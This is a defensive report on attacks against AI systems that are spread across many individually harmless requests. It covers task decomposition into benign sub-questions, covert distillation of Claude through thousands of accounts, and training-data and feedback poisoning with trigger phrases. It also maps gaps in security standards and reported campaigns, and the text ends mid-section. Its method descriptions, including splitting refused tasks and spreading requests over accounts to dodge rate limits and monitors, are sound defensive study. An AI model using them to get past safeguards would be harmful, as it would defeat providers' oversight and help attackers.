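# Modelling threats to AI systems spread across many individually benign interactions

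## How an attack can consist of harmless requests

Some attacks on AI systems consist of many requests, each of which looks harmless. The harm appears only when someone combines the answers, or when small effects accumulate in one place. Safeguards that judge requests one at a time can miss such an attack.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that rival laboratories had been collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Its example prompt, which approximates those it saw, told Claude that it was "an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asked for insights grounded in real data, with the reasoning set out in full. A student or a bank might send the same prompt, and a reviewer who saw it once would have no reason to stop it. But variants arrived tens of thousands of times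 from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. At that volume, the requests for full reasoning suggest an effort to collect training data, because worked reasoning is especially useful for training another model.

### Requests, sessions, accounts and campaigns

A *request* is one input to an AI system together with its answer. A *session* is one conversation, or one run of an agent (a model that works in a loop and uses tools), and the system normally discards its context at the end. An *account* is the identity under which a provider gives access to a customer and bills them. An account doesn't reliably correspond to one person, because an attacker can hold thousands of accounts and a company's whole staff can share one. A *campaign* is all the requests one attacker makes towards one goal, across sessions, accounts and providers.

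A *per-event control* is a safeguard that judges each request or log entry separately. A monitor is *stateless* if it uses only the present request, and *stateful* if it also uses earlier ones. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says that most language model services use stateless defences to refuse harmful tasks. One stateful monitor may reread only the current conversation, while another keeps an account's history for a year. Neither covers the whole campaign if the attacker has spread the requests over accounts that the provider cannot connect.

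### What "benign alone" means

A request is *benign alone* if a careful reviewer who saw nothing else would allow it. This excludes the many requests that pass a weak filter but that a careful reviewer would stop, because a better filter would catch those. Sun and colleagues use a strict version of the test, in which the request should be allowable when it has no history behind it and comes from an account that gives no grounds for suspicion.

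A better filter can only help so much with requests that pass this test. Suppose an attacker needs, as one part of a larger program, a function that lists the files in a folder and sorts them by date. Programmers ask for that every day. Their requests are *matched benign requests*, meaning that ordinary users want the same thing that the attacker needs as one part of a task. A classifier that judges each request separately makes the same decision when the text is the same, so if it blocks 30% of the attacker's requests for this function, it also blocks 30% of everyone else's. More training data or a larger classifier will not separate the two groups, because the text doesn't show what else the person has or what they mean to do with the function.

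Sun and colleagues built a test set to show that such matches exist for whole tasks. They took 91 programming tasks that language models refuse, broke them into 365 pieces of functionality, and assembled 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces. An innocent request counted only if its answer passed the same automatic tests as the answer to the attacker's version. A model wrote the innocent requests, so the set shows that every piece can be requested innocently, but not how often real customers do so.

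A trained classifier can detect some of the difference when attackers' requests differ slightly from everyone else's. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how often Llama Guard, an openly available safety filter, scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. It scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving a forbidden answer, and 0.60 on the fragments of split-up tasks. Training it on examples of exactly these attacks raised the figures to 0.89 and 0.76. Even under these conditions, which favour the defender, the fragments were still harder to detect than the jailbreaks. The safe prompts were also fragments of different questions, rather than harmless requests that closely matched the attacker's, which left the classifier some differences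 to learn from.

Practitioners have met the same limit in biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins for a stated medical purpose. The same methods can produce a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic's biological safety classifier allowed most of this work by design. The company concluded that in such highly technical fields, a classifier cannot both allow beneficial work and prevent harm, because it cannot reliably identify the user's intent.

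Hidden intent alone does not make an attack distributed. In another case from the same report, an app studio used Claude to run fake dating profiles. Its instructions to the model read like those of any companion app, and the fraud could not be detected from any single exchange. Yet each conversation deceived a victim by itself, without relying on earlier ones.

### Composition, extraction and deposit

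When an attack depends on something accumulating, this can happen in a finished task, in a body of training data, or in something the defender owns. These three forms of attack fail in different ways when a defender stops part of the traffic.

**Composition** combines a few different parts to complete a task. In this kind of attack, usually called a *decomposition attack*, the attacker splits a task that the system would refuse into parts that it will answer, and then combines the answers. In the version that Brown and colleagues describe, the attacker runs a weak model without safeguards on their own machine and also uses a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model breaks the task into innocent-looking questions, the strong model answers them without ever receiving the task itself, and the weak model assembles the result.

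Brown and colleagues cite the real case of the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The case illustrates what such questions look like, but it is weaker evidence of how much the answers helped him, since he could probably have found most of them with a search engine.

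In its pure form composition needs every part. Sun and colleagues define a task by the set of operations it requires, and the attack succeeds exactly when the attacker has received all of them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which introduces a test set of split-up tasks for AI agents, builds on a similar rule: no subtask may be harmful in isolation, and completing all of them must achieve the original harmful task. This gives the defender some leverage. If a task has $n$ necessary parts and the system releases each one with probability $a$, independently of the others, the attacker succeeds with probability

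$$a^n.$$

If a task has five parts and an attacker has a 90% chance of getting each one, the chance of completing the task is about 59%. However, an attacker who can try each part a second time, with the same chance, gets each part 99% of the time, which raises the chance of completing the task to about 95%.

When a task depends on knowledge, an attacker who is missing one answer can still reach a correct final answer, though less reliably, whereas a program either runs or doesn't. Brown and colleagues tested decomposition on multiple-choice biology questions and found that accuracy improved as the attacker asked more sub-questions.

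In **extraction**, an attacker collects a very large number of similar answers and uses them as training data. This is a form of *distillation*, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Distillation is legitimate in itself, and companies routinely use it to turn their own large models into cheaper ones. It becomes illicit when someone does it covertly and without permission. The data-analyst prompt is an example of extraction.

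In extraction, no single answer matters much, but each additional one helps. The best evidence for this comes from legitimate research. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on reasoning written by a stronger one, using sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 examples. Performance kept improving with scale, even when they picked the examples at random. Earlier researchers had reported that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples could produce large gains, mainly in mathematics and coding. These findings are compatible, since a small, well-chosen set may already be useful to an attacker and a large one is more useful. Blocking a tenth of the traffic therefore deprives the attacker of roughly a tenth of the data, whereas in composition the loss of one part can make the whole attempt fail.

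*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes an attacker by a *query budget* (the total number of calls to the teacher, the model being copied), a *data budget* (the number of distinct prompts available), and the features of the teacher's interface that the attacker can use. Good prompts are costly to produce at scale, so an attacker may send the same one several times and keep the best answer. The number of requests alone is therefore a poor measure of how many different prompts a campaign has used.

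In a **deposit** attack, the attacker leaves small changes in something the defender owns, such as a codebase or a training set, and need not obtain any answers. The attack may consist of code changes, documents or votes on a model's replies rather than requests in the strict sense, but it is just as difficult for a control that checks each event separately.

Some deposits need every part, just as composition does. Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *PRWeaver*, constructed 208 attacks on real software projects in which each proposed change is plausible by itself and removing any one of them disables the attack. Other deposits work once enough parts have accumulated. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in training data to make a model produce gibberish whenever it met a trigger phrase. The attack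 failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted text made up only 0.00016% of its training data. Success depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the data, so a defender who waits for that share to become noticeable would miss the attack.

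Ordinary use of a product can be enough to plant false information in the model behind it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a single user with no special access who only wrote prompts and voted on the replies. When the researchers added hundreds of these interactions to the feedback used to train a test model, the model learned false claims and repeated them in other contexts. This works only where a provider trains on user feedback, and the experiments used small models.

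A deposit can also grow after the attacker has left. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), insecure code already in a project made the code that AI agents added less secure, and the effect increased with the amount of insecure code. The experiments cover a single step, from which the paper infers that each accepted flaw can become a template for the next contribution over many rounds, and that the first flaw may come from an attacker or a careless developer. With a deposit, the defender can still inspect the harmful object as a whole because it stays in the defender's systems. This is an advantage over composition and extraction, where the attacker assembles the object elsewhere.

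### Jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks

A *jailbreak* gets a prohibited answer from a model directly. The attacker disguises the request, invents a role for the model to play, or finds an unusual string of text that defeats the model's training. With any of these methods, the prohibited content appears in a reply, so a control that checks replies one at a time has a chance of catching it.

A *multi-turn attack* works toward its goal gradually over a conversation. It may open with innocent questions and escalate, with each message building on the previous answer. A monitor that reads single messages can miss the escalation, but one that reads the whole session has all the evidence. The same is true when an attacker sends every part of a composed task in one conversation. The distributed forms are harder to detect because their parts can sit in sessions and accounts that nobody reads together,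 and because, as Sun and colleagues stress for decomposition, none of the individual answers has to be prohibited.

Usage varies on whether splitting a task across separate sessions counts as a multi-turn jailbreak. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) count it as one in *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, but their analysis shows why it deserves separate treatment. They sort monitors by whether they inspect a turn, a session or several linked sessions, and find that only monitors that inspect linked sessions can expose a task split in this way. In their formal model, an attack succeeds when some output scores high enough against the attacker's goal. That output is the latest reply in a simple conversational attack, but in a split task the attacker assembles it from several sessions, outside all of them, and the provider never holds a copy.

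Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) uses "jailbreaking" more broadly still, to describe how attackers broke their work into "small, seemingly innocent tasks" and falsely told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. The first technique is composition and the second is ordinary deception, and real campaigns can evidently use both at once. Anyone comparing products or policies therefore needs to know whether a "multi-turn" or "jailbreak" defence examines one message, one session, or many sessions.

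### How a risk assessment treats such an attack

A risk assessment usually begins with a threat, meaning someone who might do harm and how they would do it. The assessor estimates the threat's likelihood and impact, combines them into a rating, and then chooses controls that reduce either the likelihood or the impact.

The result depends on whether the assessor rates single requests or whole campaigns. The data-analyst prompt has almost no impact as a single request, and no control against it would justify the inconvenience to customers. The impact of the whole campaign is a competitor's model with capabilities copied from Claude. For extraction, the assessor could in principle estimate that impact by adding up the ratings of the individual requests, since every answer contributes a little. This does not work for composition, because four parts of a five-part program may be useless to the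 attacker without the fifth, which is no more suspicious than the others. The sum of the individual ratings would be near zero however serious the finished task. The assessor therefore has to rate the campaign as a whole, which is possible only if the framework in use allows it.

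## What security standards count as an event

Most security standards contain provisions for scenarios, series of events and correlated records, so an assessor can usually find a clause that permits treating many requests together. These provisions may still not cover a campaign of individually benign requests. If each event in a series must already be unwanted, unexpected or threatening, none of those requests qualifies, and the assessor has no events to connect.

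This argument is right about some standards and wrong about others, often depending on a few words in a definition. The definition's purpose also matters. A definition that excludes ordinary requests can keep evidence from reaching the people who monitor a system, who have to pick an attack out of live records. This is less of a problem for risk assessors, who imagine attacks in advance and can describe them however they like.

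### How risk assessments define a threat

US federal agencies use the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (NIST SP 800-30, 2012) to help assess security risks. The guide defines a *threat event* as an event or situation with "the potential for causing undesirable consequences or impact". A *threat scenario* is a set of threat events that come from one or more sources and are "partially ordered in time". The glossary gives "threat campaign" as a synonym. Partial ordering means that some events must come before others while the rest can come in any order. This suits a task split across many interactions, because the attacker can often request the parts in any order.

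The guide has a term for a campaign, but it describes a campaign as a set of threat events, each of which must have the potential to cause undesirable consequences. A request for a function that sorts files by date has that potential in principle, since the function could become part of a malicious program. But almost any programming request has it too, and an assessor who accepted this reading would have to list them all. An assessor is more likely to read "potential" narrowly and leave the request out.

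However, a footnote in SP 800-30 lets organisations specify a threat event as a single event or as a set or sequence of "related actions, activities, and/or circumstances". The members of such a set or sequence need not be threatening individually, so an assessor can enter a whole campaign as one threat event and rate it as a unit. The argument about benign requests therefore does not hold for SP 800-30 when the assessor uses this option. But assessors do not have to use it, and the guide gives no test for when actions are related.

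Other passages bring the assessor back to single hostile acts. NIST defines a threat as something that does harm through unauthorised access, unauthorised destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. An attacker who opens an account, asks permitted questions and receives permitted answers does none of these. Illicit distillation fits the definition more easily, because an attacker who uses false accounts or breaks the terms of service arguably has no authorisation. A decomposition attack through one honestly registered account is the hardest to fit.

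According to the guide, harm usually results from a series of threat events, each of which exploits a vulnerability. A benign request exploits nothing, because the model answers it as its makers intended. The vulnerability is that the system doesn't consider the answers together, and only the whole set of requests exploits it. Organisations may also decide in advance that threat events below a certain impact need no further analysis. An assessor who applies that threshold to single requests will exclude every part of a composed program before anyone has considered the parts together.

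NIST's guide does provide for adding up small risks. When an organisation combines several risks, the worst single impact normally sets an upper bound on the total. NIST warns that this bound can fail when several risks occur together or one occurs repeatedly. The warning applies well to extraction but helps little with composition, because the calculation starts from risks that somebody has already identified, and an assessor has no reason to record a risk for a harmless part.

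The guide's long list of example threat events covers the three forms of attack unevenly. For deposits, one example is an adversary who injects "false but believable data" into an organisation's systems, which describes rather well the user in *LLM Hypnosis* who votes false claims into a model. For extraction, a near match is the adversary who mines public servers and web pages for sensitive information, where each page view is allowed. For composition, the closest example is an attack through permitted channels such as email, but what is sent through the channel compromises an internal system. A separate group of examples covers coordinated campaigns, and at least includes an attacker who may not stay with one target, since in one example an adversary observes several organisations to collect what it needs.

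NIST lists the September 2012 text of SP 800-30 as final and shows no later revision. In NIST's online glossary, the *threat event* entry lists four other publications that take the term from SP 800-30, including guides to supply chains and industrial systems, and the *threat scenario* entry lists three. Anyone who amends these definitions for AI would also need to check the publications that copied them.

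The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 27005, which gives guidance on managing information security risks. ISO (2022) lists the fourth edition, from October 2022, as current. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, this edition introduced risk scenarios and put an event-based approach alongside the older asset-based one. PECB, a training and certification body, explains that an assessor using the event-based approach considers, at a high level, the sources of risk and how they affect interested parties, then develops "strategic scenarios" from them. The asset-based approach works from assets, threats and vulnerabilities. The contents list of Standards Australia's *AS/NZS ISO/IEC 27005:2024* (2024), the Australian and New Zealand edition, shows the same division in the annex, with strategic scenarios under the event-based approach and operational scenarios, with examples of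 threats and vulnerabilities, under the asset-based one.

"Event" is a neutral term in this standard. It comes from ISO's general standard on risk, where it means an occurrence or a change in circumstances. The compliance company Drata notes that such an event can have more than one occurrence, cause or consequence. A whole campaign can therefore be one event, even if nothing in it looks unwanted. For example, "A rival copies our model's reasoning through ordinary customer accounts" would be a valid strategic scenario.

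The difficulty comes when the assessor moves from that scenario to something an engineer can look for, because the asset-based approach again pairs a threat with a vulnerability. BS 7799-3, a British standard on the same subject, applies this pairing to both approaches. O'Reilly's *Scenario-Based Risk Assessment* quotes its definition of an event as "the action of a threat exploiting a vulnerability" and reports that the standard treats the two approaches as fundamentally identical. An assessor who follows that reading loses most of the freedom that the neutral definition gave.

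FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a method for expressing risk in numbers, and The Open Group, an industry consortium, publishes it as a standard. A threat event in FAIR occurs when someone acts against an asset in a way that may cause a loss. The method estimates the frequency of losses by multiplying the *threat event frequency*, the number of such acts in a given period, by the probability $V$ that one of them leads to a loss:

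$$\text{loss event frequency} = \text{threat event frequency} \times V.$$

The act doesn't have to look hostile, so a benign request can qualify. FAIR leaves open whether the analyst counts requests or attempts. Suppose an attacker tries three times a year to obtain a five-part program and has a 90% chance of getting each part, so 59% of attempts succeed. Counting attempts gives about 1.8 losses a year. Counting requests gives fifteen threat events, none of which causes a loss by itself, so an analyst who estimates $V$ for a single request gets zero.

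### How monitoring standards define an event

In monitoring, the argument about benign requests is strongest against the vocabulary of the ISO/IEC 27000 family. ISO/IEC 27000:2018 defines an *information security event* as an identified occurrence that indicates a possible breach of policy or failure of controls, or a previously unknown situation that may be relevant to security. An *information security incident* is one such event or a series of them that is "unwanted or unexpected" and likely to compromise business operations and threaten information security.

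The definition of an incident allows a series of events, but someone must have identified each event as a possible sign of trouble, and each must be unwanted or unexpected. A request for a sorting function meets neither condition. Such requests can be covered only through the phrase about previously unknown situations. Once an analyst has noticed that hundreds of accounts are sending variants of one prompt, the pattern itself can count as an event, and the incident then consists of that single event. This lets an organisation classify a campaign it has already found, but doesn't help it find one.

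ISO/IEC 27002:2022, which explains how to apply the family's controls, defines an incident as one or more related and identified events that can harm an organisation's assets or compromise its operations. This newer definition omits the words "unwanted or unexpected", which removes one of the two tests. An event must still indicate a possible breach or a failure of controls. The harm must also fall on the organisation, so the definition is a better fit when a rival copies a provider's model than when someone assembles the provider's answers into a weapon against a third party.

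Certification auditors mostly look at ISO/IEC 27001, whose Annex A lists the controls. Control 8.15 requires an organisation to keep, protect and analyse logs of activities, exceptions, faults and other relevant events. "Activities" is broad enough to include every request to a model, but the control doesn't specify whether the log should contain the text of the request or how long to keep the log. Control 8.16 requires an organisation to monitor networks, systems and applications for anomalous behaviour, then evaluate possible incidents. The volume of an extraction campaign may well be anomalous, but five unremarkable programming questions from five customers are not.

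The most direct assessment of these two controls for AI is *Input threats*, a page in the AI Exchange, an online guide to AI security from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). OWASP concludes that the ISO 27002 versions of 8.15 and 8.16 fully cover the monitoring of AI use, except that they give no details of the patterns typical of attacks on AI. This omission is minor for most attacks, but a campaign of benign requests can be detected only by its pattern, so an organisation could satisfy both controls and still have no means of detecting one.

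NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, goes further towards connecting records. Control AU-6 requires an organisation to review its audit records at set intervals for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity, as the organisation defines it. An optional extension, AU-6(3), requires it to analyse and correlate records from different repositories. A request can have an audit record however innocent it looks, so the correlated records can include benign requests if the organisation logs them.

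Control SI-4 requires an organisation to monitor a system for attacks, signs of potential attacks and unauthorised use. Its extension SI-4(16) requires the organisation to correlate information from its monitoring tools. However, a filter often produces no alert when it allows a request. If the monitoring tools are per-event controls that pass on only their alerts, a campaign of benign requests gives the correlation step no data.

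More systems also have AU-6(3) than SI-4(16). NIST publishes baselines, which are standard selections of controls for systems of low, moderate or high impact. The moderate and high baselines include AU-6(3), but no baseline includes SI-4(16), so an organisation has to choose to add it.

### How far scenario analysis and correlation cover the case

A security practitioner might reply that standards do not need a new concept. Attackers have always used steps that look innocent, such as a slow network scan or one password guess per account, and security teams deal with them by writing scenarios and correlating logs.

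This reply is largely right for risk assessment. SP 800-30 lets an assessor start from a harm and work back to its possible causes. The guide's glossary also describes *fault tree analysis*, in which an analyst takes an undesired outcome and uses Boolean logic to find the combinations of lower-level events that would produce it. For a composed attack, the outcome might be that the attacker holds a complete malicious program, with the program's five parts joined by an "and" below it. Each part is in the tree because the program needs it, whether or not it looks threatening.

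NIST warns in the guide that an assessment's starting point can bias it and cause people to miss some risks, and suggests adding a second approach with a different starting point. An assessor who works down a list of known hostile acts will probably not think of a campaign made up of harmless acts. An assessor who starts from the finished program can find such a campaign, but only if they realize that someone could assemble the program from permitted answers.

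The reply is weaker for monitoring. Suppose an attacker requests the five parts from five accounts over two weeks, and the provider's filter allows them all. If the provider correlates only alerts, it has none to correlate. If it correlates audit records under AU-6(3), it has all five requests, mixed in with everyone else's. To recognise them, it needs logs that include the content of requests, not just times and account numbers, and it must still have the earliest record when the last request arrives. It also needs a way to link the five accounts and a description of which functions together make up the forbidden program. AU-6(3) guarantees none of this, though the organisation may have arranged some or all of it under other controls.

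Extraction is easier to detect by correlation, because the analyst doesn't need to know in advance what the attacker wants. If the provider can group the accounts, the large number of similar requests is visible. But even good correlation covers only the organisation's own records. If the attacker gets three of the five parts from one company and two from another, both companies can comply fully with AU-6(3) even though neither has records of all five.

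The reply therefore succeeds for a provider that keeps full records, can link the accounts and knows roughly what combination to look for. That situation is realistic, and existing standards do not make the defence impossible. But a reviewer should not accept "we have implemented AU-6(3)" as evidence that a framework covers these attacks. The reviewer needs to see what the logs contain, how long the organisation keeps them, how it groups accounts and which combinations it searches for.

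### What AI-specific guidance adds

Of the guidance written for AI, OWASP's answers the argument most directly. One of its controls, "unwanted input series handling", deals with attacks that "would otherwise appear benign at the individual input level". No single input has to be suspicious. The control tells defenders to examine the inputs of each user or source over time and to look for signs such as these:

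- a series of small changes to the same input, which may mean that someone is searching for a weakness;
- inputs that cover the possible range very evenly or very randomly, which may mean that someone is copying the model;
- far more requests from one user than is normal;
- groups of very similar inputs within a period of time, even if the attacker sends unrelated requests in between.

All of these are signs of repetition or volume. They suit detecting extraction, but a composition attack may consist of five different requests, each sent once. OWASP comes closest to addressing composition in its advice on logging for systems with several AI agents, where it tells defenders to watch for collusion, including "complementary data access reconstructing restricted datasets". This is a form of composition, because agents combine data that each is allowed to access into a dataset that none of them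 is allowed to have. The advice is about agents on a shared platform, but a provider could apply the same idea to customers' accounts.

OWASP acknowledges that the control works only where the defender can reliably group inputs by user, source or context, and that attackers may spread their inputs over several identities. It adds that researchers and testers may behave much like attackers.

The guide also acknowledges the weaknesses of rate limits, which cap how often someone may use a model. In its example, an attack that needs 10,000 requests takes about seven days at one request a minute. With a hundred accounts, each under the same limit, it would take less than two hours. OWASP mentions this problem and suggests also capping total use. It says that low-frequency and single-attempt attacks "remain unaffected", and gives the example of prompt injection, in which a model receives hidden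 or manipulative instructions. A five-request composition attack falls into the same category.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE updates continually. Its entry on model extraction describes an adversary who queries a model repeatedly and collects the answers into a dataset. The attack is therefore defined as a series of queries, none of which has to be abnormal. The matching countermeasure is narrower because it limits the number and rate of queries per user, and an attacker with many accounts counts as many users.

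Among formal standards, EN 304 223 from the European body ETSI goes furthest. It dates from December 2025, is a full European Standard, and sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It requires operators to log the actions of both the system and its users, and recommends that they analyse the logs for anomalies, security breaches and unexpected behaviour over time. The examples it then gives are data drift and data poisoning, which are changes in the model. An operator could therefore comply by checking whether the model's answers have changed, without comparing one user's sessions with each other.

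ISO/IEC 27090 is meant to give guidance on security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft in 2025, and readers can check its current stage with ISO. OWASP's page lists the handling of input series as "not covered yet in ISO/IEC standards". According to the same page, ISO 27002 has no control for rate limits.

NIST has two AI projects under way, and both changed names in 2026. An executive order of 29 September told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", without altering documents already published. The Cyber AI Profile therefore became the Cyber SI Profile, and the project may appear under either name.

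NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security outcomes, to AI. The only full text so far is a preliminary draft from December 2025. NIST planned to publish the next version, the initial public draft, during 2026. In spring it was still discussing the contents and invited the public to a working session on changes to the profile (NIST, 2026). In August, the *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) still listed the profile as a draft. No new version appears in NIST's *News & Updates* between late June and 22 October, and in mid-November NIST's project page, *Cyber AI Profile*, gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

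In the preliminary draft, organisations monitor their networks, staff, suppliers and software to find "potentially adverse events". This is close to the older definitions, since the monitoring only covers events that are potentially adverse. For software, including AI systems, NIST suggests monitoring inputs and outputs for adversarial inputs and abnormal AI behaviour. It adds: "For human initiated AI activities, standard cybersecurity practices apply." A person who sends a model harmless requests is initiating AI activity, so for this attack the draft relies on the standards that leave the gap.

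The draft's monitoring entries refer to several OWASP controls, including those on rate limits and access to models, but not to the control on input series. Adding that reference would be an easy improvement to the next draft.

The profile covers protecting an organisation's AI systems, using AI for defence, and protecting against attackers who use AI. When an attacker assembles a malicious program from a provider's answers and uses it against someone else, the provider's own system isn't obviously compromised and the victim never sees the requests. The draft doesn't clearly assign this case to either the provider or the victim.

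NIST's other project adapts the SP 800-53 controls to AI through *overlays*, which are selections of controls adjusted for a particular kind of system. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five planned uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. Its latest text is a January 2026 outline of the predictive AI overlay, which NIST (2026) circulated for discussion and intends to include in two later reports. Most of the attacks described so far involve generative models and agents, for which the page has no draft overlay.

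The overlays could do a great deal without any new control, because they can make an optional extension such as SI-4(16) part of the normal selection and specify what "unusual activity" means in AU-6. But the project's stated aim is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. Copying a model's abilities can count as a loss of confidentiality, but a composed attack on a third party may leave all three intact at the provider. The overlay for generative AI would therefore have to include such attacks explicitly.

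### Amendments that would close the gaps

Most of these gaps could be closed with a phrase, an example or a setting rather than a new standard. An organisation can adopt the change in its own framework without waiting for the standards body. Entries marked "inference" are proposals based on the wording of the clause, and the others use something a source already contains.

| Clause | What it misses | Smallest amendment |
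|---|---|---|
| SP 800-30, threat event | Treating related actions as one event is optional | Use the existing footnote, and require at least one threat event that consists only of permitted actions (the requirement is an inference) |
| SP 800-30, threat | Harm through authorised use | Add "or authorised uses whose combined results cause harm" (inference) |
| ISO/IEC 27005:2022, Annex A | A link from a strategic scenario to individual requests | Add a campaign of benign requests to the examples of scenarios in A.2.6 (inference) |
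| FAIR, threat event frequency | Whether to count requests or attempts | State that the unit is one attempt at a goal (inference) |
| ISO/IEC 27000:2018, incident | A series whose members are not themselves security events | Add "or a series of occurrences that together indicate a possible breach" (inference) |
| ISO/IEC 27001, 8.15 | The content of requests and how long to keep it | Set both according to the longest campaign the organisation wants to detect (inference) |
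| ISO/IEC 27001, 8.16 | Patterns typical of attacks on AI | Refer to the AI Exchange's patterns for input series |
| SP 800-53, AU-6 and AU-6(3) | Which combinations of records matter | Include named combinations of permitted requests in the organisation's definition of unusual activity (inference) |
| SP 800-53, SI-4(16) | Requests that caused no alert | Add "including records of activity that the tools allowed" (inference) |
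| AI Exchange, input series | Small sets of dissimilar requests | Extend the warning about complementary data access from agents to user accounts (inference) |
| AI Exchange, rate limit | Attacks with few requests | None within the control; refer to the amended control on input series (inference) |
| MITRE ATLAS, limit on queries | One attacker with many accounts | Apply the limit to linkable groups as well as single users (inference) |
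| ETSI EN 304 223, log analysis | Patterns in users' behaviour across sessions | Add these to the examples of what to look for over time (inference) |
| NIST Cyber SI Profile, software monitoring | Human-initiated campaigns of benign requests | Add the AI Exchange's control on input series to the references (inference) |
| NIST control overlays, generative AI | No draft text yet | Select AU-6(3) and SI-4(16), with the amendments above (inference) |

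## Recorded campaigns against AI providers

Since February 2026, AI providers and the US government have described several large campaigns in which most requests looked ordinary, which makes the gaps in security standards more serious. Most of these campaigns involved distillation, and most of the published detail comes from Anthropic.

### Distillation campaigns against Claude

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and its reply. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three campaigns together averaged about 670 exchanges per account, but Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so its average was more than 3,400.

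Individual requests were for work that ordinary customers also want, such as coding, data analysis or grading answers against set criteria. Requests from one account could be repetitive and concentrated on a few skills, but a business that automates a single task produces much the same pattern. Clearer signs of a campaign appeared only when accounts were compared. DeepSeek's accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Moonshot used several types of account, which according to Anthropic made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

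Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many customers try a new model on its first day, so a single account's switch would have been weak evidence of a campaign.

In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic described a later, far larger campaign in which operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba collected more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, covers the letter. In its September report, Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

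These totals cannot be added together, because both cover 1 May to 5 June, but they are compatible. If the June count was complete and all of it fell in May or later, the remaining 122 million exchanges would have taken place in the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July, at about 2.2 million a day. That is below the reported peak, so the campaign may have grown after Anthropic sent its letter. Anthropic may also have traced more of May's traffic to Alibaba by September than it had in June. The June count can add at most the exchanges it recorded in the last nine days of April, so the published figures for the whole period come to between 151 and 180 million.

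The account counts are harder to match. In September Anthropic described two main pools of accounts but gave a size for only one, nearly 5,000. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba moved its traffic to the other. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a single account's history could mix several companies' campaigns.

Alibaba's system added the same instruction to every request so that Claude would write out its reasoning. As with the data-analyst prompt, only its repetition across thousands of accounts was suspicious. Once a comparison across accounts has identified the wording, a stateless per-event control can search for it, at least until the attacker changes it.

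In some campaigns, the requests came from real users. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded requests from users of its own Kimi models to Claude, showed them Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. DeepSeek did the same with requests from selected customers. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, answered its users with its own models but saved their conversations and replayed them to Claude.

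The people who wrote these requests had no part in the attack. One was an employee who wanted help with a technology company's internal documents. A careful reviewer would have judged that user's intentions correctly and allowed the request. Even a perfect reading of the text could not have revealed that another company was collecting the answer. An account that carried such traffic would have shown a mix of unrelated people's work, which might suggest a reseller but would not identify the company behind the attack.

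Other parts of these campaigns were less benign. Moonshot and DeepSeek also used material from one session in another to recover reasoning that Anthropic hides from users, so a monitor confined to one session had access to only part of each attempt. Another lab, which Anthropic does not name, sent over twelve thousand test requests. Most of them failed, and the lab then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked. Controls on single requests had a reasonable chance of detecting these tests.

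Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, used Claude largely to clean up reasoning it had already collected. A single request of this kind looks like an editing job. In a later campaign aimed at cybersecurity skills, Zhipu collected answers from another US company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them, so neither provider received both the collection requests and the grading requests.

The SenseTime case is hard to describe as a campaign. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges. SenseTime was the *access coalition*, the party that receives and pools a set of answers, but it had sent none of the requests. Even a provider that could link accounts perfectly would have found only separate customers with separate purposes. Anthropic also says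 that MiniMax used a shell company to run a *proxy reseller*, a service that resells access to AI models through many accounts and hides the real user. Because the service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect their answers.

### Campaigns against other providers

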